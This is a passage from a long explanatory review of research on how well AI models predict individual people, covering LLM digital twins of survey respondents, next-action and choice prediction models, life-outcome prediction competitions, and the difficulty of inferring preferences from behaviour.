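The twins also represented some groups better than others, which the researchers call representation bias. They tended to be more accurate for graduates than for people with less schooling, and for political moderates than for people with strong views. The result for moderates may come partly from the closeness measure, which favours people who tend to answer near the middle of the scale. In Park and colleagues' study, which counted exact matches, moderates were among the people the interview-based twins predicted least accurately.

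The researchers use "ideological bias" to mean more than a preference for a political party. For example, the twins objected less than the real participants did to companies using algorithms to hire staff. The twins also trusted other people more, and were kinder about donors who give to both political parties, whom the participants judged harshly.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew far more about fees and surcharges than the people they represented, and they more often chose the textbook answer to questions about using data in decisions. But hyper-rationality doesn't explain all of their mistakes. In a study of default effects, the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected, people showed the effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding whether to become organ donors. The twins showed it for organ donation but not for green energy.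 Organ donation is the subject of a famous paper on defaults, so the model probably reproduced the published finding instead of predicting these participants' answers.

The same thing seems to have happened with misinformation. Earlier research found that reminding people about accuracy helps them choose true headlines over false ones when deciding what to share. The reminders had this effect on the twins but no reliable effect on the participants. A test based on well-known experiments can therefore make a model look good at predicting people when it has only learned the published results.

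### Where the twins did better, and what experts expected

The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was higher for questions about thinking skills, technology, personality and conflict. It was lower for politics, for judgments of whether something is good or bad, and for questions where one answer makes a better impression. For instance, the twins' ratings of how creative an idea was did not correlate significantly with their human counterparts' ratings. The poor result for politics is surprising because the twins were given each person's party and ideology, but only 12 outcomes were political, and some concerned unusual questions such as how to judge those two-party donors.

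Peng and colleagues also asked 68 people to predict the results of five of the experiments. The group, which they call experts, included 27 academics, 20 students and 15 managers. For each experiment, they saw the average answer in one condition and estimated the average in the other, for people and for twins. The effect on people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the predictions for them in all five experiments, but the effect on twins fell outside the interval of the predictions for twins in three. Intuitions about people are evidently a poor guide to how their twins will behave, so a company can't safely rely on its managers to notice when a twin's answer is wrong.

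### Why two studies of twins disagree

In an appendix, Park and colleagues applied each of Peng and colleagues' five tests to their own twins. They reached a more favourable conclusion about whether twins capture the individual, because twins built from a person's full record agreed more with that person than with a generic simulation. When these twins gave a different answer from the generic simulation, they matched the person 67% of the time, while the generic answer would have been right at most 25% of the time. The accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with the full record, slightly less than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently those groups answered. The twins had almost no partisan lean.

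This reply shows that rich personal records can reduce most of the distortions on survey questions. The exception was hyper-rationality in economic games. But the reply uses different people, records and questions, so it doesn't explain why the other twins did so badly.

The newer model probably doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ, although one used Claude Opus 5.5 and the other mainly GPT-4.1. Park and colleagues originally built their twins with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1. Switching to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the GSS by about four points, both for twins with the full record and for twins with only demographics. The two gains differed by 0.2 points, which could be chance. The personal record therefore improved accuracy about as much with GPT-4o as with Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues' data are public, and running Opus 5.5 on their questions would directly test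 whether the model explains the difference.

The choice of metric explains only a little of the apparent conflict. When Park and colleagues' average errors on the Big Five are converted to the closeness measure, demographic twins score 0.84, full twins 0.88 and the participants' own retest 0.93. On this insensitive measure, the full record therefore added more than 0.04, compared with 0.002 in the other study.

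Noisy questions could also lower the correlations. Peng and colleagues' main results compare each twin with a single answer, with no retest to show how stable that answer was. But noise could account for the whole difference only if people's answers were almost random. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins had a correlation of 0.61 on the Big Five after correction for noise. For noise to reduce a correlation of 0.61 to the observed 0.197, people's retest correlation on the new questions would have to be about (0.197 ÷ 0.61)², or 0.10.

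That leaves how the questions relate to the record. The best evidence is a comparison within Park and colleagues' study, where the same model used the same interviews to predict the same people's answers to different kinds of question.

| Question | Twins' correlation across people | Corrected for noise | People's retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, yes-or-no | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GSS, ordered options | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
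| Big Five traits | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The GSS figures estimate the correlation between underlying opinions, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation between answers, but this can't explain the drop for the games. The twins distinguished people fairly well on questions about topics people discuss in an interview about their lives. They did worse on the games, which the interviews hardly touched, than Peng and colleagues' twins did on average. The games also involved real money, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop is due to unfamiliar questions and how much to the difficulty of predicting behaviour.

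A comparison with decision trees, a conventional statistical method, points to the same explanation. Peng and colleagues trained the trees on other participants' full records and their answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, matched trees trained on about 180 people. In the other study, the interview-based twins were about as accurate as trees trained on 200 people. Relative to the trees, the twins therefore performed similarly in both studies, and the main difference was how informative the personal records were about the questions.

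This suggests that a better language model would improve the weaker results by only a limited amount without better information about the person. The trees' accuracy isn't a firm limit, because 650 people is a small sample for learning how 500 earlier answers relate to a new one, and trees trained on more people might do better. But most of those 500 questions were meant to capture lasting differences between people. If the answers help so little in predicting how someone will react to a new situation, researchers may need to collect a different kind of data.

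### Whether twins can replace some human answers

Researchers often want to know about a population rather than any one person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why, even for this purpose, a twin that gets the average right usually isn't good enough. Suppose a set of twins reproduces the average and spread of people's answers perfectly, and someone then shuffles the twins so that each is paired with the wrong person. The average and spread stay the same, but the predictions now contain no information about individuals.

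Individual information matters because researchers can't know in advance that the twins' average is right. They have to question some real people, measure how far off the twins are, and correct for it. If every twin is off by the same amount, such as one point too high, researchers can detect this with a small human sample, and the corrected predictions will be excellent. But if the errors differ unpredictably from person to person, researchers need nearly as many people as they would without the twins.

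When estimating an average, the most that twins can save depends on their correlation with the people they represent:

people needed with twins ÷ people needed without = 1 − correlation²

This assumes unlimited free predictions and the best possible weighting of them. At the correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found, a survey that would otherwise need 1,000 people would still need about 961. At 0.56, the figure for Big Five traits in the table above, it would need about 686.

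Wang and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 data to test whether digital twins could reduce the number of people needed in 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. The researchers then added a study of how members of each American party think the other side sees them. They chose it as an easier task for the twins because a person's party is directly relevant to the answer. Across the two sets of tests, newer models and richer personal records improved some scores but didn't reliably reduce the number of people needed. The reduction was also often unstable when the human sample was small, which is a practical problem because twins are meant to keep that sample small.

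## Predicting what a person will do

A digital twin usually chooses among the few answers a questionnaire allows. Behaviour is more open-ended, and how hard it is to predict depends on how detailed the prediction is and how far ahead it is made. It is easy to predict that a friend will check their phone tomorrow, but much harder to predict which message they will open first. An accuracy figure for behaviour therefore means little unless we know what else the person might have done. The human benchmark is how well people predict their own behaviour, but many studies don't ask them to.

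### The next few minutes

Phones and computers record a lot of behaviour that people might not think to mention in an interview. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that turns these records into statements about the user. An AI model describes what is on the screen, then a language model proposes statements from this description and gives each a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, for example, the program might infer that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4).

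The program searches its earlier statements for related ones and revises them. If someone looks up ice cream recipes while writing a paper, it stores a tentative statement about distraction, and raises its confidence in that statement if the same thing happens in a meeting. Each statement also has a rate of decay, so "is debugging a memory leak" stops counting sooner than "is a PhD student".

In a test with 18 people, the program read each person's last 200 emails, and the person then judged a sample of its statements about them. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Some of the accurate statements were safe guesses, such as that the user knows investing carries risks. A simpler version that could neither search nor revise earlier statements had 74% of its statements rated accurate, though people preferred the full version's output. The full version's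 confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.17. Overall, this was only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 from giving every statement a confidence of 76%, mainly because the model was too cautious.

The users' own judgment was the answer key, so this test can't show that the program knows anything about people that they don't know themselves. Most of the statements also describe the present. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, went on to predict what users do next, with a model called LongNAP. It works in five steps:

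1. LongNAP reads descriptions of the person's last 16 actions and writes a short note about what they seem to be doing.
2. It uses the note to search a memory of its earlier notes and observations about the same person.
3. It revises the note using what it finds and predicts the next eight actions.
4. Once the person has acted, another AI model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the prediction with the real actions and gives it a score from 0 to 1.
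5. Training makes notes and predictions like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the best note goes into the memory.

Suppose a researcher has just opened critical reviews of their paper. LongNAP might write a note that they will probably revise it. If its memory includes notes that the researcher puts off writing and likes to divide up work with coauthors on Slack, it would then predict that they will open Slack and message their coauthors.

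The data came from the phones of 20 adults over four weeks in 2021. An AI model converted 1.9 million screenshots, covering about 1,800 hours of use, into descriptions of roughly 360,000 actions. The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth. An action lasts about 15 seconds, so a prediction of eight actions covers only about two minutes of phone use.

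LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which could look up the person's past actions but wasn't trained on them. Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predicted sequences scored at least 0.5, the researchers' threshold for a good match. This rose to 25.9% for the tenth of cases in which its 20 predictions for the same moment were most alike, a measure of its confidence. LongNAP's lead over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13% when the researchers trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning about the individual, which few of the tests on survey answers could show.

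The 17.1% depends heavily on how strict the AI judge is. A score of 0.5 means the predicted and real sequences involve roughly the same activities, with some details missing or in the wrong order. The same judge also supplied the training scores, so LongNAP may have learned to write the kind of sequence this judge scores highly. Two of the researchers compared the methods' predictions by hand, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it isn't evidence that 17.1% of the predictions were good.

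The judge may also have marked down some correct predictions because of their wording or because of errors in the record of what the person did. That record consisted of an AI model's descriptions of screenshots. When Shaikh and colleagues compared similar descriptions with ones people had written for the same events, the average score was only 0.60.

Some people were predictable because they did the same thing all day. One of the two highest-scoring users, at 0.46, used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and Gemini scored 0.40 on that user when it saw only the most recent actions. The study had no baseline that repeated each person's most common sequence of actions, so it's hard to say how much of LongNAP's success goes beyond recognising a routine. LongNAP could probably do better, since it used a small model and the researchers stopped training early to save money.

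Nobody asked the 20 people what they were about to do. They would have had a large advantage over the AI in some cases, because someone who picks up the phone to text their sister knows this before anything appears on the screen. Their advantage might have been much smaller in predicting which video would distract them afterwards.

### The next choice in an experiment

Choices in psychology experiments are easier to score because participants usually press one of a few buttons. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on such choices. The researchers converted 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, into text and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on it.

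Each text follows one participant through a session. In a typical experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins or loses. Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and everything that has happened in the session so far, including the person's earlier choices. It will therefore make different predictions for someone who keeps returning to a machine after a loss than for someone who switches straight away.

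The researchers tested Centaur on participants it hadn't trained on, using the probability it gave to each choice a participant actually made. Converting their logarithmic scores back gives a typical probability (geometric mean) of 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama without the extra training, and 57% for the specialised models psychologists had developed for particular kinds of experiment. Guessing between two equally likely options would score 50%, though some experiments had more options. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than the original Llama when the experiment had a new cover story, an unfamiliar number of slot machines, or logical reasoning problems, which the training data had excluded.

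Centaur's result against the specialised models is less impressive because Binz and colleagues gave each of those models a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each participant's habits during the session. Fitting the specialised models to each person's early choices would have been a fairer test of whether Centaur models behaviour in the experiments better.

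In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu looked for these habits by removing the description of the task. Centaur could still beat the specialised models without the description, but it fell behind them in other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

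Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four without any instructions, and even when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. It beat them on two of the four when only the sequence of button presses remained. But Centaur was more accurate with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it does use information about the task.

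The "J" test is weaker evidence than it appears because Centaur's task was to predict the participant's next choice. The rest of the text showed that the participant often pressed other keys, so a good prediction should ignore the instruction to press "J". Liu and Ding instead treat ignoring it as a failure to understand instructions.

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but object to treating it as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about a participant.

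This objection matters to psychologists, but it doesn't affect whether AI can predict what people do. If a person tends to repeat their last choice, a model that detects this has learned something real about them. But Centaur needs many examples of the same person making the same kind of choice within a single session, and people rarely make the decisions they care about most, such as changing careers. Centaur's results also come from participants' immediate choices, and nobody asked them to predict those choices beforehand.

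### Years ahead

The best-known test of long-range prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, with its main results published in 2020. It used an American study of more than 4,200 families with children born around 2000. Researchers could use almost 13,000 pieces of information collected between birth and age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

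The 160 submitted models included conventional statistics and machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls their results sobering. For grades, the best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best scores for several other outcomes were similar or lower. Rare events add to the difficulty. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so a model could be right 94% of the time by never predicting an eviction.

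An R² of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44, about as high as the correlation between people's self-reports and their friends' ratings of them. Sociologists and psychologists can therefore describe similar levels of accuracy very differently. Accuracy at this level is useful for comparing groups of children, but it leaves most of the differences between individual children unexplained.

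Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out why the predictions were so poor. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people with identical records + error in estimating the average for those people

If ten children have identical records but different grades, the best a model can do is predict their average grade. The researchers call the differences between the ten children's grades irreducible error. Predicting the wrong average is learning error, which a better method or a larger sample could reduce.

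The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to see what the records had left out, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The interviews suggest three sources of irreducible error, which have quite different implications for AI.

Missing data is the easiest problem to fix in principle. A girl the researchers call Lola was predicted to have a grade average of 3.04 out of 4, but she had 3.75. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. The survey didn't ask about this, but a long interview might have found it.

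Measurement error occurs when researchers ask about the right thing but record it badly. Hennessey, whose average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71, had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of the four options, but it did not capture that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. A model could not distinguish her from children who were merely distant from their mothers.

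No record made at age nine could contain later events. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and his grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

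These explanations are plausible, but they came from people looking back on their lives, who may name an obvious cause even if it wasn't the real one. Other children probably lost a parent and still kept up their grades. The researchers reduced the risk of finding what they expected by not telling the lead interviewer how each child had done, and by including some children whose grades the model had predicted well.

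Learning error is harder to see in an interview, but it must have been large. Even if an expert had narrowed the information down to 1,000 items, a simple model that allowed for interactions between pairs of items would have had 500,500 parameters to estimate from the records of 2,121 children. Collecting more information about each child would reduce the missing data but could make this problem worse. A language model might do better because it has already learned from its general training that a parent's death matters more than most other things in a record.

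*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the teams' models made very similar errors, and takes this as a sign that some people are intrinsically hard to predict. But every team used the same records, so the models would also have made similar errors if those records had left out something important.

### How much is chance

Researchers can estimate part of the role chance plays in whether someone has a child. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition the team ran to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data from 2020 and earlier. One version used a detailed survey of 1,382 people, and the other used government registers on the families, work, income and homes of about six million people, going back to 1995.

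The researchers scored models by F1, which combines two percentages. Recall is the share of people who had a child that the model correctly identified, and precision is the share of its predicted births that actually happened:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Prediction | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated intentions | 0.64 | – |
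| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated limit set by chance | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Its overall accuracy works out at about 91%, compared with 78% for predicting that nobody would have a child. For the best register model, the same calculation gives 87% and 85%, respectively. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 score easier to achieve. When the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model's F1 score fell to 0.63, much closer to the register model's.

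The more advanced methods didn't help. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes turning a person's register entries into a plain-text account of their life that a language model can read. A language model fine-tuned on such accounts scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method based on decision trees. Adding more people to the data also improved predictions only marginally after about 100,000 people for the registers and 1,000 for the survey.

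To estimate the role of chance, the researchers simulated a population in which only age, relationship status, intentions and luck determined who had a child. Luck covered how quickly people conceived, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. They then fitted a model that had information on everything except luck. Its score is the limit in the table, which depends on how many births one attributes to failed contraception.

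If the estimate is right, chance in reproduction explains only some of the best models' errors. The rest must come from incomplete or inaccurate data, imperfect methods, and kinds of chance that the simulation left out, such as a relationship ending in 2022. The true limit could be lower because of that omitted chance. It could also be higher for a model with medical records, because the simulation attributes differences in fertility between people of the same age to luck, and doctors can measure some of those differences.

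Chance limits people's predictions as well as models'. Bella couldn't have foreseen her father's death at age nine, and a couple trying for a baby don't know how many months it will take. For outcomes that depend mostly on chance, an AI might predict as well as the person does without being very accurate.

Lundberg and colleagues expect distant outcomes to be more predictable when the same outcome in the past is a good guide to the future. Education may also be easier to predict than most outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted it about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better.

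### The model against the person's own forecast

None of these scores can tell us whether a model predicts someone's behaviour better than they do. That takes a head-to-head test.

*Neuroscientists can predict your behavior better than you can* (Wolpert, 2010) describes an early study that compared brain scans with people's own intentions as predictors of their behavior. Emily Falk, Matthew Lieberman and others at the University of California, Los Angeles, scanned 20 people, mostly students, as they viewed messages about the importance of sunscreen. The participants also said how much they intended to use it over the next week. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with thinking about oneself, correctly predicted for about three-quarters of them whether their sunscreen use would increase. Their stated intentions correctly predicted this for fewer than half.

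The study had only 20 participants, far too few to settle anything. The researchers developed their model on ten participants and tested it on the other ten, repeating this for about 180,000 different splits. This shows that the result didn't depend on one lucky split, but every split used the same 20 people. The participants also reported their own sunscreen use at the end of the week, so the outcome wasn't measured independently.

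The participants' forecasts were also suspiciously bad. If a yes-or-no forecast is right less than half the time, reversing every answer would make it more accurate. Lieberman described the aim as predicting whether people would increase their use "beyond what they say they will do". If the researchers defined the outcome that way, they were looking for the part of behaviour that people's statements had missed, which put those statements at a disadvantage.

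Rogers and Aida's comparison of voters' predictions with official turnout records is much better evidence. In their 2008 surveys, a short list of the past elections each person had voted in predicted whether they would vote more accurately than they did themselves, without advanced AI. Combining the list with people's own predictions was slightly more accurate than using the list alone.

The more recent Dutch competition also lets us compare the models' predictions with people's own expectations. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, or more children, and when. A simple statistical model using only these answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models did better. The winner scored 0.76, which closed 40% to 55% of the gap between the intentions-only score and the estimated highest score that chance allows.

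That result supports combining a model with what people say about themselves, because the winning model also used their stated intentions. When Sivak and colleagues retrained it and another leading model without those intentions, both did substantially worse, and nothing else in the survey could make up for the loss.

The size of the winner's lead is also uncertain. The test group contained 395 people, of whom about 87 had a child, and the 95% confidence interval for the winner's score runs from 0.68 to 0.83. Choosing the best of 69 models by their results on these same people will also have inflated the winner's score. The improvement over intentions is probably real, but it may well be smaller than 0.12.

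The intentions also differed somewhat from forecasts. Someone may intend to have a child within three years but think it unlikely, because their partner is reluctant or they have been trying for a long time. Asking people directly how likely they were to have a child might therefore have produced better predictions. On the other hand, the statistical model learned from other people how often stated intentions lead to births, which corrected for some of the overconfidence people show when predicting their own behaviour.

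In both of these studies, combining the person's answer with other information worked best, but the answer helped much more in predicting births than in predicting votes. This is probably because voting is partly a habit, so a person's record already includes past votes, and their stated intention adds little. People usually decide to have a child after much thought, and the record contains no earlier births to help predict a first child. If so, AI should rival self-prediction soonest for things people do repeatedly without much reflection, such as checking their phones, and latest for decisions they have made but not yet acted on. Two outcomes are too few to establish this, but it would be easy to test on purchases or exercise, where some choices are habitual and others planned.

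For a fair comparison, researchers must also hide the model's prediction from the person until the outcome is known, because seeing it may change what the person does. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested this in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* using the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict from a person's demographics whether they would give up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and half, or more than half. Some participants saw their prediction before deciding.

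Seeing the prediction didn't significantly increase the number of people who gave an amount outside the predicted range, but the ranges were so wide that they would hide most changes. Participants did tend to give less within the range, and those who most dislike having their freedom restricted were more likely to give less than the predicted range. Giving fell most among people who never saw their prediction because an earlier participant, acting as a human overseer, had decided not to share it. Knowing that a prediction exists may therefore be enough to change people's behaviour, even if they don't see it.

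## Inferring what a person wants

People who imagine an AI that knows what they want usually mean one that knows their reflective preferences, which are what they would want after informed thought. A model that predicts someone's clicks has learned their revealed preferences, and a digital twin that predicts their survey answers has learned their stated ones. Official records show who voted or had a child, but nothing records a person's reflective preferences.

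### Clicks and regrets

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) compares inferring what a person wants to using sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long sound takes to return, and the crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. Similarly, inferring wants from behaviour requires a theory of how wants lead to behaviour. The researchers call this an inversion problem and think algorithm designers often mistake it for a prediction problem.

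Their main example is a fictional smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they had been buying only small bags. Since the owner finishes whatever is in the house, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are accurate, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

The same thing can happen with a social media feed. Suppose a feed shows a user 100 arguments between strangers and 100 long articles, and we can ask her afterwards about everything she clicked on.

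| Type of post | Clicks | Glad she clicked | Sorry she clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Long articles | 20 | 18 | 2 |

A perfect model of her clicks assigns 60% to the arguments and 20% to the articles, so it puts the arguments at the top of her feed. More data would make those percentages more precise, but the click data doesn't include the last two columns. Asking her about even ten clicks of each type would probably reveal the problem.

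Some evidence suggests that real feeds work this way. Kleinberg and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who were cut off from social media ended up happier. They also cite an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that the main feed in the United States ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after adjusting for the user's interest in the posts. In India, it did the same with posts by friends of another religion. Users said they valued both groups' posts equally. They may have said so partly to avoid looking prejudiced, but two other results suggest that quick, automatic clicking was at least part of the cause. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no such bias, and time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version of the task.

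Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. If the two diverge for some type of content, clicks are probably a poor guide to whether people want it. Designers can also survey a small group and apply the results to similar users. Neither method is complete. Reading to the end is less automatic than clicking, but still biased. To work out what people would choose without any automatic behaviour, researchers would need a mathematical model of that behaviour, which psychologists mostly haven't developed. Partial corrections can still help. Search engines, for example, improved once their designers allowed for people's habit of clicking on the top result.

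All this depends on what counts as a preference. Kleinberg and colleagues define it as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can measure true preferences. Their definition suits the Doritos case well, but it suits less well someone who deliberately fills a watchlist with documentaries because they like to think of themselves as serious, and then enjoys the comedies they watch instead.

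### Opposite wants, same behaviour

The choice of definition is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

They describe a person with two components. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and lapses. The behaviour, or policy, is the result of applying one to the other:

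p(R) = π

The observer knows a person's policy π perfectly and wants to find their reward function R. Suppose Sam always buys apples instead of crisps at the shop, but always eats crisps instead of an apple when a friend brings some round. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

| What Sam wants | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|
| Apples more than crisps, everywhere | Picks the better option, but gives in when crisps are in front of him |
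| Crisps more than apples, everywhere | Picks the worse option, but takes crisps when they are in front of him |
| Apples at the shop, crisps at home | Always picks the better option |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

The first two rows give Sam opposite wants but predict exactly the same behaviour. A helpful friend who believed the first would stop bringing crisps, which would be wrong if the second were true. Watching Sam in more situations wouldn't show which row is right, because every row can be extended to fit whatever he does next. If he also eats crisps at the cinema, the third row can be extended to say that he wants crisps at the cinema.

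Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring an explanation's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program for the first row becomes a program for the second with a few extra characters, which reverse the sign of the values and have the planner reverse them back. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of wants from its opposite. The third and fourth explanations are even simpler, because they contain little beyond the information that every explanation needs to reproduce the behaviour.

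The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, since it must also specify every bias and its strength. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's wants would have to include such details. The claim that this explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The results about opposite wants and empty explanations have been proved, but they assume a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable.

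None of this matters for ordinary prediction. If two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. Wants are different because an assistant has to act on them, and the explanations of Sam's behaviour lead to different actions. Asking Sam doesn't help in principle either, since his answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the second explanation can be extended to say that he misreports what he wants.

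### What assumptions can do

People often agree when they infer what someone wants, so they must be relying on beliefs beyond what they observe and a tendency to favor simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice or a plausible thing to want. One is that people usually mean what they say about their wants. Another is that choices people make when tired or tempted are worse evidence of what they want than choices they make at leisure.

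With a standard model from behavioural economics, we can use two choices to distinguish a person's ordinary patience from an extra pull towards the present. Many people would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but $10 next Sunday over $5 next Saturday. The model multiplies the value of any delayed reward by a factor β, and by a further factor δ for each day of delay. β represents the pull towards the present, and δ represents ordinary patience. The first choice implies that 5 is greater than βδ × 10, so βδ is less than 0.5. In the second choice, both rewards are delayed, so β cancels out and δ must be greater than 0.5. If one day's delay matters little in itself, δ is close to 1 and β is below about 0.5.

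Most economists assume that β reflects a lapse in self-control, so that the person "really" wants the $10. The calculation doesn't show that the pull is a mistake, because the same numbers would fit someone who cares more about the present and sees nothing wrong with that.

Language models have presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, and a model asked about Sam would be unlikely to suggest that he secretly tries to get what he hates, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. The difficulty comes when people disagree about whether a choice is a lapse or a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people gave different answers about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A model can learn what most people would say about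 such cases, but it can't learn who is right from more data about one person's behaviour.

### Choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on people's stated preferences about entire lives. The researchers wrote 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs, covering family, work, friends, hobbies and death, then varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Americans read pairs of stories and were asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The analysis, weighted to match the population, covered 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

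In this study, the correlation between two sets of choices is roughly the share that agree minus the share that disagree. The percentages below are based on this approximation.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

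So GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that it knows people's preferences better than they do. Another person is a poor predictor because people sometimes choose carelessly and have tastes of their own. GPT-5.4 was more consistent, with a retest correlation of 0.83 to 0.88, and tended to choose what most people would.

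The researchers estimated how much of the result this explains. In their model, people answer at random 30% of the time and otherwise follow a stable preference, and on an average pair 80% of people truly prefer the same story. Someone who always picked the majority's favourite would then match a given person about 71% of the time. Someone who knew that person's own stable preference would match them about 85% of the time, missing only because some answers are random. GPT-5.4's 68% is close to the 71%, and it had identified the majority's favourite in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs, so it had learned most of what can be predicted from people's shared preferences. Predicting each person's own preference instead of the majority's would add the 14 points between 71% and 85%.

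Information about the individual didn't help GPT-5.4 close that gap. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, money, work and long life. Neither version predicted meaningfully better. A long interview might help more, since Park and colleagues' twins had far more than eight answers to draw on. But the eight questions were directly relevant to the choice.

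The study also compared how much weight people and GPT-5.4 gave to different parts of a life. When the model answered directly, its values for longevity and the absence of hardship at work, relative to income, were within 50% of the human estimates. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but both values were off by between 50% and 150%. A model can predict which life someone will choose without getting their trade-offs right, but it would need the right trade-offs to advise them.

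The study scored the model's predictions against a hypothetical choice between lives that no respondent had lived. Most respondents made that choice in two or three minutes, so the results concern stated preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be reproducing people's biases along with their preferences.

### When a profile does not reveal the preference

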